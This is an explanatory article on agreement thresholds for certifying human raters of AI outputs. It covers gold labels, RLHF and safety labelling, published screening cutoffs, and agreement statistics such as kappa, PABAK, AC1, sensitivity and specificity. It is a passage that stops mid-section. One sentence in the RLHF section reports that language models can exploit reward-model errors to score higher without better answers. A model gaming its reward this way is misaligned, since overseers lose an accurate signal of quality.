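# Agreement Thresholds for Certifying Human Evaluators of AI Outputs

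## What does certifying an evaluator by agreement mean?

Organisations that build AI systems employ people to judge what the systems produce. For example, a rater might mark which of two chatbot answers is better, or whether a single answer could do harm. Many organisations require applicants for this work to pass a blind test. The applicant labels items that experts have already labelled, without seeing the experts' answers, and passes if the two sets of labels match often enough. The agreement threshold is the minimum level of agreement needed to pass. Radiology has certified readers of medical images in much the same way for decades, so part of the evidence about such tests comes from medicine.

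### The certification chain

Certification by agreement starts with the incumbents, the experts or staff whose judgement the organisation already trusts. They label a batch of items, and their answers become the reference labels, which count as correct from then on. An item with a reference label is a gold item. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training AI models that includes advice on working with clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts, recommends that experts label alone before discussing anything and later reconcile selected items instead of going over the whole batch again. Once people have discussed an item, matching answers are weak evidence of what each would have answered alone.

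Next, the candidate, who wants to become a rater, labels gold items without seeing the reference labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024), a survey of how the makers of text datasets control quality, notes that the organiser can make this test as hard as they like. Examples copied from the written guidelines check only that the candidate has read and understood them, while unseen items demand more. The organiser then computes a score. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which the candidate's label matches the reference label. Some testers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. Candidates who reach the cutoff pass.

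These tests can be short. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI tutors treat students, tested crowd workers on ten items with a cutoff of eight, and 24 of 33 recruits passed. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, used 50 items and a kappa cutoff of 0.75.

A certified rater moves on to new items that have no reference label. Organisers often mix more gold items, unmarked, into this work. Klie and colleagues describe how organisers retrain raters who get too many of these wrong, send back their batches, or drop the raters. For the items without reference labels, the organisation depends largely on having admitted the right people.

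*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. It used the rankings to train a second model to predict which outputs the contractors would prefer, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model rated highly. The paper says this aligned the system to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors, whom the screening test had helped to select, and the researchers themselves.

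### What happens to the labels

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a rater finds better. Developers use such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they first train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

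P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Training minimises −log P(chosen beats rejected), which raises the scores of answers raters chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

In this calculation, a wrong label changes the reward model's scores more than a correct one when the model already favors the better answer. If the model scores the better answer 2 points above the worse, it gives the better answer an 88% chance of winning. A correct label then widens the gap by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.88, or 0.12, while a wrong label narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.88, about seven times as much.

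Reward models can still tolerate a fair amount of random error, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on a benchmark where guessing gives about 0.5. The score fell to 0.804 with 25% of the labels corrupted at random, and to 0.532 with all of them random. Raters' real mistakes are less evenly spread, though. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, and that reward models tend to memorise the erroneous patterns in their data, which the language model can then exploit to score higher without writing better answers. Lambert lists a preference for long answers among the biases developers have to watch for in preference data. A rater who reliably picks the longer answer may do more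 damage than one who makes occasional careless mistakes.

A safety label records whether an output is harmful or breaks a policy. Developers use these labels to train and test filters that check users' requests and the AI system's answers. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for finance, medicine and law. Three AI models assigned its training labels, and human experts labelled the 2,275 examples in its test set. One of the paper's examples is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction that allows for risk, so the request is for help with deception, but a rater who does not know the term would probably mark it harmless. As a training label, that mistake trains the filter to let such requests through. It is arguably worse in a test set, where a filter that correctly catches the request is scored as wrong.

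AI models now produce much of this feedback. Lambert reports that a human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI label less than a cent, but finds that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones. Experts also provide labels for setting up the AI judges. The workflow in *Thomson* exists to supply these gold labels. A human rater in this role produces fewer labels than before, and each one influences many more judgements.

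### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

The score on a blind test measures agreement, which means giving the same answers as someone else. Agreement is easy to confuse with consistency, which means giving the same answers as oneself when an item is repeated, and with accuracy, which means giving the right answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recounts that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff drew a similar distinction in 1980, using the terms reproducibility, stability and accuracy. His "accuracy" has the same weakness as every test in this field, because the tester computes it as the deviation from a standard that someone has to supply.

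A rater can be consistent even if no one else agrees with them. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that its author, working alone, labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decisions at least 99% of the time on phrases that recurred weeks or months later. The paper notes that this shows one person applied the scheme stably, and that a second person might have applied it differently.

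Most raters are much less consistent on harder material. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowd workers labelled 200 items across four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They matched one another's labels 66.7% of the time and their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. The study was small and used items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these figures are lower than ordinary work would give. They still matter for certification because a rater's inconsistency limits how closely they can agree with any answer key. On the offensive-language items, which had two possible labels, workers matched their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time. If the two sittings were independent, even an answer key written to suit such a worker would match their labels only about 85% of the time.

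Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would explain why raters differ, but their own check did not support this. Raters who disagree with each other but stick to their own answers presumably hold different views, while raters who also contradict themselves are probably facing an ambiguous item or not paying attention. For the check, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories did not predict the scores.

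A study can measure all three properties separately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge how similar pairs of AI responses were. It compared raters with one another, showed some pairs again later in reversed order, and included catch items in which the two responses were identical, so the right answer was beyond dispute. Agreement about similarity of meaning was low, at 0.329 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the same raters rated repeated pairs consistently. They were therefore not answering at random, and seem to have had different ideas of what counts as similar. The catch items measure accuracy, but only on the easiest cases, and they test attention more than judgement.

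Low agreement also doesn't establish who is right. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones. The newcomer marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two, and exact agreement was 39%. The newcomer would have failed a certification test based on agreement with the other two. The agreement figures don't show whether the newcomer saw stigma where there was none or the other two had stopped noticing it.

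### Three kinds of reference label

A mismatch between an evaluator and a reference label means different things depending on where the label came from. Some labels come from a later outcome, such as a biopsy that shows whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram was cancer. If a radiologist's reading of the mammogram differs from the biopsy result, the radiologist was probably wrong, although the needle may have missed the tumour. The label doesn't depend on how other radiologists read the same image, except that their readings often determine who has a biopsy.

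The nearest equivalent for AI outputs is an answer that a machine can check. Lambert gives the example of mathematics, where a developer can build a preference pair from one correct and one incorrect solution without asking a rater. But checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning, so a candidate has good reason to disagree with the outcome label when a solution reaches the right number through faulty steps. Most requests to chatbots also have no outcome to check.

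When there is no known correct answer, organisations often use consensus instead, usually that of an expert panel but sometimes that of a crowd. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had German speakers label TikTok content for hate speech and took the majority answer as the standard. An outside expert then labelled 120 of the items blind, matching the majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert and the majority differed on about 14 items, mostly ones that had already split the crowd. On any of these, the expert or the majority may be wrong, or both labels may be defensible. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers to call this last case "variation", since "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

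A reference label can also come from an organisation's policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes "Do not offer financial advice", a rule that DeepMind asked its raters about. Suppose a chatbot explains why many savers choose index funds. Whether that is advice depends on what the company counts as advice. A candidate who answers differently from the company may have misread the rule, or the rule may be too vague to settle the case. The candidate may also understand the rule perfectly but disagree with the company's definition of advice. If the company wants raters to apply its own decisions to new cases, this candidate has failed too, although their only mistake is about what the company wants.

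Companies do not always want raters to act as an extension of the designers. Coyne distinguishes that role from two others, in which raters supply evidence about some matter or hold a degree of authority as representatives of the public. If a company wants to learn what the public finds offensive, Coyne advises against using gold labels at all, because people who differ from the designers are part of what it is trying to measure. Preference labels raise a further doubt, because RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference and that the task captures it. If a rater has no settled preference, the label cannot be accurate because there is no preference for it to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the assumption holds to varying degrees across tasks, content and raters.

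A candidate can therefore miss a cutoff for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of problems with labels: raters who did not follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items that contain too little information, questions that depend on personal values, and raters who are the wrong people for the task. Rejecting a candidate makes sense if they did not follow the instructions or are wrong for the task, but it does not fix vague instructions, which will also confuse the next candidate. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters.

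A high score can also mislead. Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way, and a candidate may share the incumbents' misreading. An organisation certifies people because it wants accurate labels, but its test measures agreement with reference labels, which amounts to accuracy only to the extent that those labels are right. It could restrict the test to items with a checkable outcome, but those may be quite unlike the items that need human judgement. Suppose a test has 50 yes-or-no items, and its reference labels come from incumbents who got five wrong. A candidate with perfect judgement would score 90%, while one who made the same five mistakes would score 100%. With a cutoff of 95%, the organisation would certify only the second candidate.

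## What tests do AI developers and annotation vendors use?

Published cutoffs for people who label data for AI mostly fall between 70% and 90% agreement, so a candidate can usually pass while differing from the reference labels on at least one item in ten. The tests themselves vary. Some use examples written to illustrate the guidelines, while others use real users' requests. The reference labels may come from a company policy, the research team's own preferences or senior specialists.

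### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI recruited candidate raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Because some of its users' requests were sensitive, OpenAI wanted raters who were good at recognizing and handling them. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening.

OpenAI's researchers collected prompts and answers, some of them likely to provoke strong negative feelings because they were, for example, toxic, sexual, violent or political. They labelled this material themselves and measured how often each candidate flagged the same items. They also had candidates rank several model answers to real users' prompts by overall quality, and compared the rankings with their own. Candidates then wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, each candidate named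 the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

Ouyang and colleagues used what they call "soft" cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Nobody could score the self-report objectively, so the researchers made the final choice by judgement from anonymised results. Presumably, a candidate could get in with 73% or miss out with 78%. The paper doesn't give the number of items or a reason for choosing 75%.

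The self-report is the only part of this screening where a candidate could benefit from knowing something the researchers did not. Someone who recognised a slur the researchers had missed would lose a point on the flagging test, but might gain from naming the group it targets.

OpenAI also kept revising its instructions after it had chosen its raters. It asked them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A candidate's agreement with the researchers on "overall quality" at hiring is weak evidence of how well they would apply the reversed order.

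Meta relied more on fixed scores when it selected raters for Llama 2, a family of openly released models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe four tests in sequence:

1. A timed 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to go on to the other two, where they needed an average score of 4.
2. A set of 42 questions covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and included two written answers. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
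3. In another 31 questions, candidates graded and ranked answers to prompts. Members of Meta's team had answered the questions first, and candidates passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26, which means at least 27, or 87%.
4. Candidates wrote responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts. Meta's staff judged whether each response was good enough to use, and candidates needed an average above 4.

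The 31-question test has the highest agreement cutoff, although it depends most directly on the team's preferences. This may seem surprising, since people are likely to disagree more about which answer is better than about what a written policy forbids. Touvron and colleagues do not explain either figure, or how they chose a reference label when team members disagreed. Content managers also reviewed the answers that raters wrote for training after passing, corrected small faults and rejected answers that needed major changes.

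### Tests since 2024

POLLUX is a benchmark of how well AI models write in Russian, built largely by researchers at the bank Sber. Its raters scored more than 50,000 answers, mostly on a scale of 0, 1 or 2, against criteria such as creativity and factual accuracy. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that candidates needed a relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models before they could take a test. They then trained on sample texts for each criterion. Some samples were clearly good or bad, and the ambiguous ones came with short instructions on how to reason about them.

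For the examination, a supervisor in each field prepared tasks and reference answers with comments. Candidates passed with a "matching coefficient" of 0.7. Martynov and colleagues do not define the coefficient, so it is unclear whether scoring an answer 1 when the supervisor gave it 2 counts as a complete miss. When the scores differed, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how much they really disagreed. This is useful because comments can distinguish a candidate who misread the criterion from one who has a defensible view. Martynov and colleagues do not say whether a good argument ever led a supervisor to change the reference answer.

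Martynov and colleagues say the examination also let them use only two experts per answer on most specialist criteria, whereas three people from a general crowd scored simple ones such as excessive repetition. Agreement among the experts averaged 0.89 on the team's own measure, where 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.95 for the correctness of results but only 0.76 for creativity. If the same 0.7 threshold applied to every criterion, it was much harder for candidates to meet on creativity than on correctness.

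Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, expressed their agreement cutoff as a kappa value. Their raters, 14 Bangla-speaking undergraduates who knew the events of the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, labelled about 200,000 social media comments from that period as positive, neutral or negative. People, not AI systems, wrote the comments, but the labels are used to train and test AI models, and the paper describes later checks more fully than most.

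Admission required a kappa of at least 0.65. All 14 candidates passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. The test may have helped by showing raters where they had misread the guidelines, but it provides no evidence that people below 0.65 would have done worse work, because no candidate scored that low. The cutoff is also just below the lowest score, and the paper does not state whether the team set it before seeing the results.

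Once work began, 2% of the items were gold items. Raters whose agreement fell below the required level had to stop, retrain on the kind of ambiguity that had caused the disagreement, and qualify again. The team also reviewed the affected batches. Two people labelled every comment, so each rater would have seen about 570 gold items during the project if the work was shared equally, while no entry test described here has more than 100.

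The two raters agreed on 78.4% of comments, and senior validators decided the rest. Alim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 for this stage, which seems too high for that percentage. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions as the finished dataset would agree about 37% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.784 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.66. If the lower figure is right, the raters' agreement with each other during the work was barely above the level required for entry.

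*Trust or Escalate*, a study of AI judges by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), used a much shorter test. The researchers recruited on Prolific, a site for hiring study participants, and asked for fluent English, a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier work. Candidates then labelled ten examples that the researchers had written from their guidelines, and 21 people scored above 80%. That meant getting at least nine right, whereas *SafeTutors* accepted eight. On two-choice items, requiring nine instead of eight makes passing by guessing about five times less likely.

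Jung and colleagues wanted the test to find people who understand the guidelines and follow them carefully. Ten examples built from the guidelines suit that purpose, but they reveal less about judgement on hard cases. In the main study, three to five raters who had all passed the test compared each pair of chatbot answers. They still disagreed, and more so on difficult pairs. An average of 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on pairs where the AI judges had been confident enough to decide, compared with 81.5% on pairs where the AI judges had abstained.

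The TikTok hate-speech study *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gave eight recruits a 50-item qualification test and kept six. In a later 200-item pilot, these six reached only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement measure like kappa that can handle more than two raters. Their labels for the 50 test items then became part of the reference set for evaluating AI models.

*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes two stages of selection. Seventy applicants for outside rater positions scored model answers from 1 to 5, corrected faulty ones, wrote better ones where necessary, and briefly justified their low ratings and corrections. The team selected raters for their consistency with reference scores, the clarity of their reasons and their knowledge of the field. All raters, including the project's own staff, then labelled 100 gold items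 and reviewed their errors through individual reports and group debriefings. Only raters who met the project's thresholds for agreement with the experts could continue, but *PLLuM* does not disclose those thresholds. If the team measured agreement after the debriefings, the result would partly reflect how well raters had absorbed the experts' views.

Outside raters could qualify only for neutral prompts. Staff of NASK, the Polish research institute that had prepared the recruitment test, received extra training in ethics and safety and handled every controversial, toxic or adversarial prompt. The stated reasons were to keep outsiders from seeing distressing material by accident and to have people with legal and contextual knowledge judge the difficult cases. As a result, only insiders labeled the riskiest prompts, though the policy seems considerate. OpenAI had done nearly the opposite, screening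 outside contractors specifically for their handling of sensitive material.

### Credentialled specialists and outside suppliers

A degree or professional licence does not always exempt a candidate from testing. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 expert-level tasks, recruited university researchers and experienced practitioners and tested them in their own fields. The candidates then completed trial work under the same instructions as the full project. At least one senior specialist reviewed this work and returned or rejected it if it fell short. Revision gives a capable person who misunderstood the format another chance. However, the result depends on the reviewers' judgement, which an outsider cannot recompute as they could a score.

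*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) describes a smaller project in which researchers ultimately selected annotators by mutual approval. They chose six mental-health experts from applications and interviews and had them annotate a single counselling conversation. They kept three, based on how well each followed the guide and how much time each could offer. All three had over ten years of professional experience. After further checks, the researchers kept the two who consistently endorsed each other's annotations. This mutual approval could mean that the two were the most accurate of the group, or that they shared an approach to counselling that the third did not.

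Other projects rely on credentials at the start and remove unreliable raters later. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judges, used 46 contractors who each had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. A separate team handled recruitment and quality control. It could exclude people for failing attention checks or for low agreement with other raters, but not for reasons involving the two metrics being compared. This rule stopped the researchers from dropping raters whose answers hurt the result. The team excluded one person, and the paper reports that adding that person's 14 reviews back to the other 933 changed the main figure from 72.4% to 72.3%. *Auto-Features* (2026), a paper on car adverts, also describes screening annotators after the work. It used an AI model's labels as the reference and removed two of 44 annotator identities.

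In these accounts, labelling companies and hiring platforms mainly supply candidates, while the client sets the test. OpenAI applied its own screening to people who came through Scale AI. For PLLuM, KODA.AI contracted the outside raters, but NASK wrote the recruitment tasks. *Xpertbench* drew some of its specialists from vendor partnerships and put them through the same two stages as everyone else. Any earlier screening by the supplier would affect who reached the client's test, but the clients do not describe it. Jung and colleagues name one such filter, Prolific's approval rate. A candidate with a 99% rate has satisfied nearly all previous clients, so the rate is itself a record of agreement with clients.

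### How the cutoffs compare

The table lists the tests that compare candidates' answers with reference labels. A dash means the test's published description omits that detail.

| Test | Items | Source of reference labels | Measure | Cutoff | Retakes | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, flagging and ranking | – | OpenAI researchers | Percent agreement | 75%, applied flexibly | – | – |
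| Llama 2, sensitive topics and ranking (Touvron and colleagues) | 42 | Meta's criteria | Percent agreement | 80%, plus 4 out of 5 for writing | – | Staff review of written answers |
| Llama 2, answer quality (Touvron and colleagues) | 31 | Meta team members | Number of matches | 27 (87%) | – | As above |
| Jung and colleagues | 10 | Researchers, from their guidelines | Percent correct | Above 80% (9 of 10) | – | Three to five raters per item |
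| POLLUX (Martynov and colleagues) | – | Supervisors in each field | "Matching coefficient" | 0.7 | – | Two experts per answer on most specialist criteria |
| *PLLuM*, calibration | 100 | Experts | Agreement, type not given | Undisclosed | – | Supervision by task coordinators |
| Alim and colleagues | – | – | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | After retraining, for raters already at work | 2% gold items, two raters per comment, blind audit |

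The numbers in the cutoff column are not directly comparable. Alim and colleagues' 0.65 is a kappa, so it looks more lenient than it may be. If their test had the same mix of labels as their finished dataset, it would require about 78% agreement, which is between OpenAI's 75% and Meta's 80%. The difficulty of the items matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. Scoring nine out of ten on examples written to illustrate the guidelines may be easier than scoring 75% on real requests where the researchers themselves hesitated.

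None of the projects in the table gives a reason for the level of its numerical cutoff. Several do explain why they tested people. OpenAI wanted raters who would notice sensitive content, Jung and colleagues wanted people who would follow the guidelines, and Martynov and colleagues wanted to check that their training had worked. These are good reasons to test people, but they do not explain why the cutoff should be 75% and not 65% or 85%. OpenAI acknowledged that its numbers were guides and that people made the final decision. In other projects, a precise cutoff such as "more than 26" of 31 can give the impression that it was calculated, but nobody has published a calculation.

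Retake rules also go mostly unreported. Only Alim and colleagues describe a way to requalify, and it applies to raters whose work quality had dropped. If a project lets rejected candidates try again on the same items, its cutoff is effectively lower than the stated one, because some will pass by luck or by remembering the questions. Readers can't adjust for this unless they know the project's retake rule.

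### How often researchers disclose these details

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, report their use of human raters. It covered 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers published at the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. An AI model extracted the details from each paper. On a separate set of 41 papers, the model matched the researchers' final, agreed labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people reading the same papers matched each other.

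Researchers usually reported how they had recruited raters (90.4% of tasks), what expertise the raters had (86.5%) and how many items they labelled (86.0%). They much less often released the guidelines (34.1%), gave the raters' language proficiency (24.0%) or reported whether the raters had any training (18.7%). Readers can therefore often learn that "experts" or "crowd workers" supplied the labels, but not what those people had to learn or demonstrate before starting.

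These rates may make the field's practices look better than they are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours researchers who give labelling some prominence. However, some researchers may have trained their evaluators without reporting it. The extraction is also less reliable for items that require interpretation, such as expertise and quality control, than for plain facts such as pay.

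Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, and more slowly after that. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these venues, introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and labelling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

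Studies that used people to evaluate a model's outputs consistently reported less about recruitment, pay, training and quality control than studies that used people to build a dataset. The number of these evaluations grew sharply after 2022. In many of them, a main result, such as a finding that people prefer one model's answers to another's, depends on raters whose qualifications readers have little way to check.

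## Which measure of agreement should the cutoff apply to?

A cutoff means little until the tester specifies which statistic it applies to. OpenAI applied its 75% cutoff to the share of matching answers, while the team that labelled Bangla comments applied its 0.65 cutoff to kappa. The same candidate could pass under one statistic and fail under the other. The choice matters most in safety work, because unsafe outputs are usually rare. When a test has reference labels, separate cutoffs for sensitivity and specificity are generally best. Kappa and related statistics are more useful for comparing raters with one another when there are no reference labels.

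### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a test has 200 outputs, and the reference labels mark 10 of them as unsafe. Rater A labels every output safe and so matches the reference on 190 of them, or 95%. That would meet every percent-agreement cutoff that OpenAI or Meta has published. Rater B catches 8 of the 10 unsafe outputs but wrongly flags 12 safe ones, and so matches the reference on 186 outputs, or 93%. Rater A therefore scores higher than Rater B on percent agreement, despite missing every unsafe output.

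The psychologist Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 to correct for matches that would happen anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. In the reference, 5% of outputs are labeled unsafe, and B marks 10% as unsafe. By chance, both labels would be "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of outputs and "safe" on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, for a total of 86%. B's kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50, so B achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Rater A never uses "unsafe", so A's expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 = 95%. A's observed agreement is also 95%, so A's kappa is 0.

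Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why percentages from different studies are not comparable without a correction for chance agreement. First, chance agreement depends on the number of categories. People labelling at random agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. Second, it depends on how evenly the items fall into the categories. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two people labelling at random in that proportion agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

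*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes by the statistician Martin Bland, gives a medical example of how this can mislead readers. A panel judged whether caesarean sections performed because of fetal distress had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If every reviewer had called 80% of the operations appropriate at random, pairs would have agreed on 68%. The review did not report how often the reviewers actually called an operation appropriate, so its readers could not tell whether the judgements had any validity.

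### Why a kappa cutoff does not carry over to another test

Suppose the tester builds a test with 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs of the same difficulty as before. B still catches 80% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 6.3% of the safe ones. B's percent agreement falls to 87%, but kappa rises to 0.74. The table gives the results for the same two raters at four levels of prevalence.

| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Rater A, percent agreement | Rater B, percent agreement | Rater B, kappa |
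|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 94% | 0.18 |
| 5% | 95% | 93% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 91% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 50% | 87% | 0.74 |

Rater A's kappa is 0 at every level. Rater B's varies because B wrongly flags a fixed share of the safe outputs. When nearly all outputs are safe, even a small share produces more wrong flags than right ones.

With a kappa cutoff of 0.65, B fails the 200-output test at 5% prevalence but passes the balanced one, even though B's skill is the same. An organisation that adopts another project's kappa cutoff would therefore also have to use that project's mix of items. The same problem arises within a single project. Testers have good reason to add unsafe items, because a natural sample contains so few, but *Measurement in Health and Disease* warns that kappa will then be higher on the test than in the population the raters go on to label.

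The notes also derive the effect for two raters who both make mistakes. If each is right with probability q on every item, and a share p of the items belongs to the first category, then

kappa = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(1 − 2q)² + p(1 − p)]

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, however common each category is. Their kappa is 0.64 when the two categories are equally common and 0.25 when one makes up only 5% of the items. This calculation assumes that raters are equally accurate on both categories, which Bland calls a very strong assumption, but the 200-output example shows the same pattern without it.

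Raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, which some statisticians call a paradox. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because they take reliability to mean the ability to tell the categories apart, and raters can be highly accurate without that ability when one category is very common. They show that when a category is rare, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the 200-output example, the reference and B gave 30 "unsafe" labels in total. Both labeled the same 8 outputs "unsafe", which accounts for 16 of the 30 labels, or 53%. This is close to B's kappa of 0.50.

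This argument seems to justify using kappa to describe one set of labels. But a certification test is supposed to measure the candidate, and B's ability is the same on both tests.

### Adjusted versions of kappa

Statisticians have proposed several replacements that do not fall so sharply when a category is rare. One of them, prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets expected agreement at 50% for two categories, whatever labels the raters used. The formula then reduces to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale. On the 200-output test, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.86, so the lazy rater again scores higher.

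For two categories, PABAK equals an older coefficient called S, to which Artstein and Poesio raise two objections. S assumes that a rater acting by chance would use all categories equally often, although we can estimate from the labels how often people use each one. A tester can also raise S by adding categories that nobody uses. Adding two to the form would raise B's score from 0.86 to 0.91.

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on the assumption that raters guess only on some items. For two categories, he estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' rates of using one category. This estimate shrinks as the category becomes rarer, whereas kappa's expected agreement grows. Two careful raters who agree on almost everything therefore keep a high score even when one category is rare. For the 200-output test, though, AC1 is 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B.

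Either adjustment is reasonable when both raters are known to be trying. A tester can't assume that of a candidate, because someone who wants the job and has noticed that most outputs are safe has a reason to behave like Rater A. On the balanced test, kappa, PABAK and AC1 are all about 0.74 for Rater B. A tester who controls the mix of items can therefore avoid most of this dispute by balancing the test and publishing the mix.

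### Scoring missed and false flags separately

Even on a balanced test, a single agreement score has the problem of combining two kinds of error, missing unsafe outputs and flagging safe ones. Suppose Rater C takes the 200-output test, catches only 4 of the 10 unsafe outputs, and wrongly flags one safe output. C's percent agreement is 96.5% and kappa is 0.52, both higher than B's, even though C missed six unsafe outputs and B missed two. On the balanced test, C's kappa is 0.39, lower than B's 0.74.

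Sensitivity and specificity show the difference directly. A has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, B has 80% and 94%, and C has 40% and 99%. These figures stay the same when the tester changes the proportion of unsafe items, provided the items remain equally difficult. If an organisation required 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, B would pass, while A and C would fail on sensitivity.

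The two rates also let an organisation estimate how well a rater will perform at work. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, B will catch about 80 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag about 625 safe ones, so roughly one flag in nine will be right. C will catch 40 and wrongly flag about 52. An organisation with plenty of second reviewers would want B, while one that automatically deletes every flagged output might prefer C, but neither could see this trade-off from a kappa cutoff.

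This approach needs a reference label that the organisation is prepared to treat as correct. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note on text-analysis software, considers accuracy stronger evidence than agreement between independent coders, but says that trusted standards are rarely available. If they were, people would only need to code small subsamples as a test. A set of gold items is such a subsample, so a certification test is one of the few situations where accuracy can be measured, to the extent that the reference labels deserve trust.

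Separate scores have practical drawbacks. Sensitivity depends only on the unsafe items, so on the 200-output test each one is worth 10 percentage points. Sensitivity also depends on which unsafe items the tester chose. If they are all blatant, B's sensitivity might be close to 100% and reveal little about harder cases. For a policy with a dozen categories of harm, the tester would need a rate for each category or have to decide which categories matter. Even so, certifiers have found it useful to separate types of error. The US B Reader programme, which certifies doctors to read chest X-rays for dust diseases, scores bias separately from inconsistency.

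### Comparing raters when neither has the right answers

An organisation may also want to know how well two incumbents, or two certified raters at work, agree with each other. Sensitivity is awkward for this because it depends on whose labels count as correct. B caught 80% of the outputs labelled unsafe in the reference. If B's labels were the standard, the sensitivity of the reference labels would be only 8 out of 20, or 40%, while kappa would still be 0.50.

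*Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a survey in which schoolchildren answered the same questions on a form and in an interview. Kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.82 for whether a child smoked now, and 0.10 for whether they had coughed during the day or at night since Christmas. The researchers could tell that the cough question was unreliable without knowing which set of answers was true.

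Kappa has a rival for this purpose. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement in place of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

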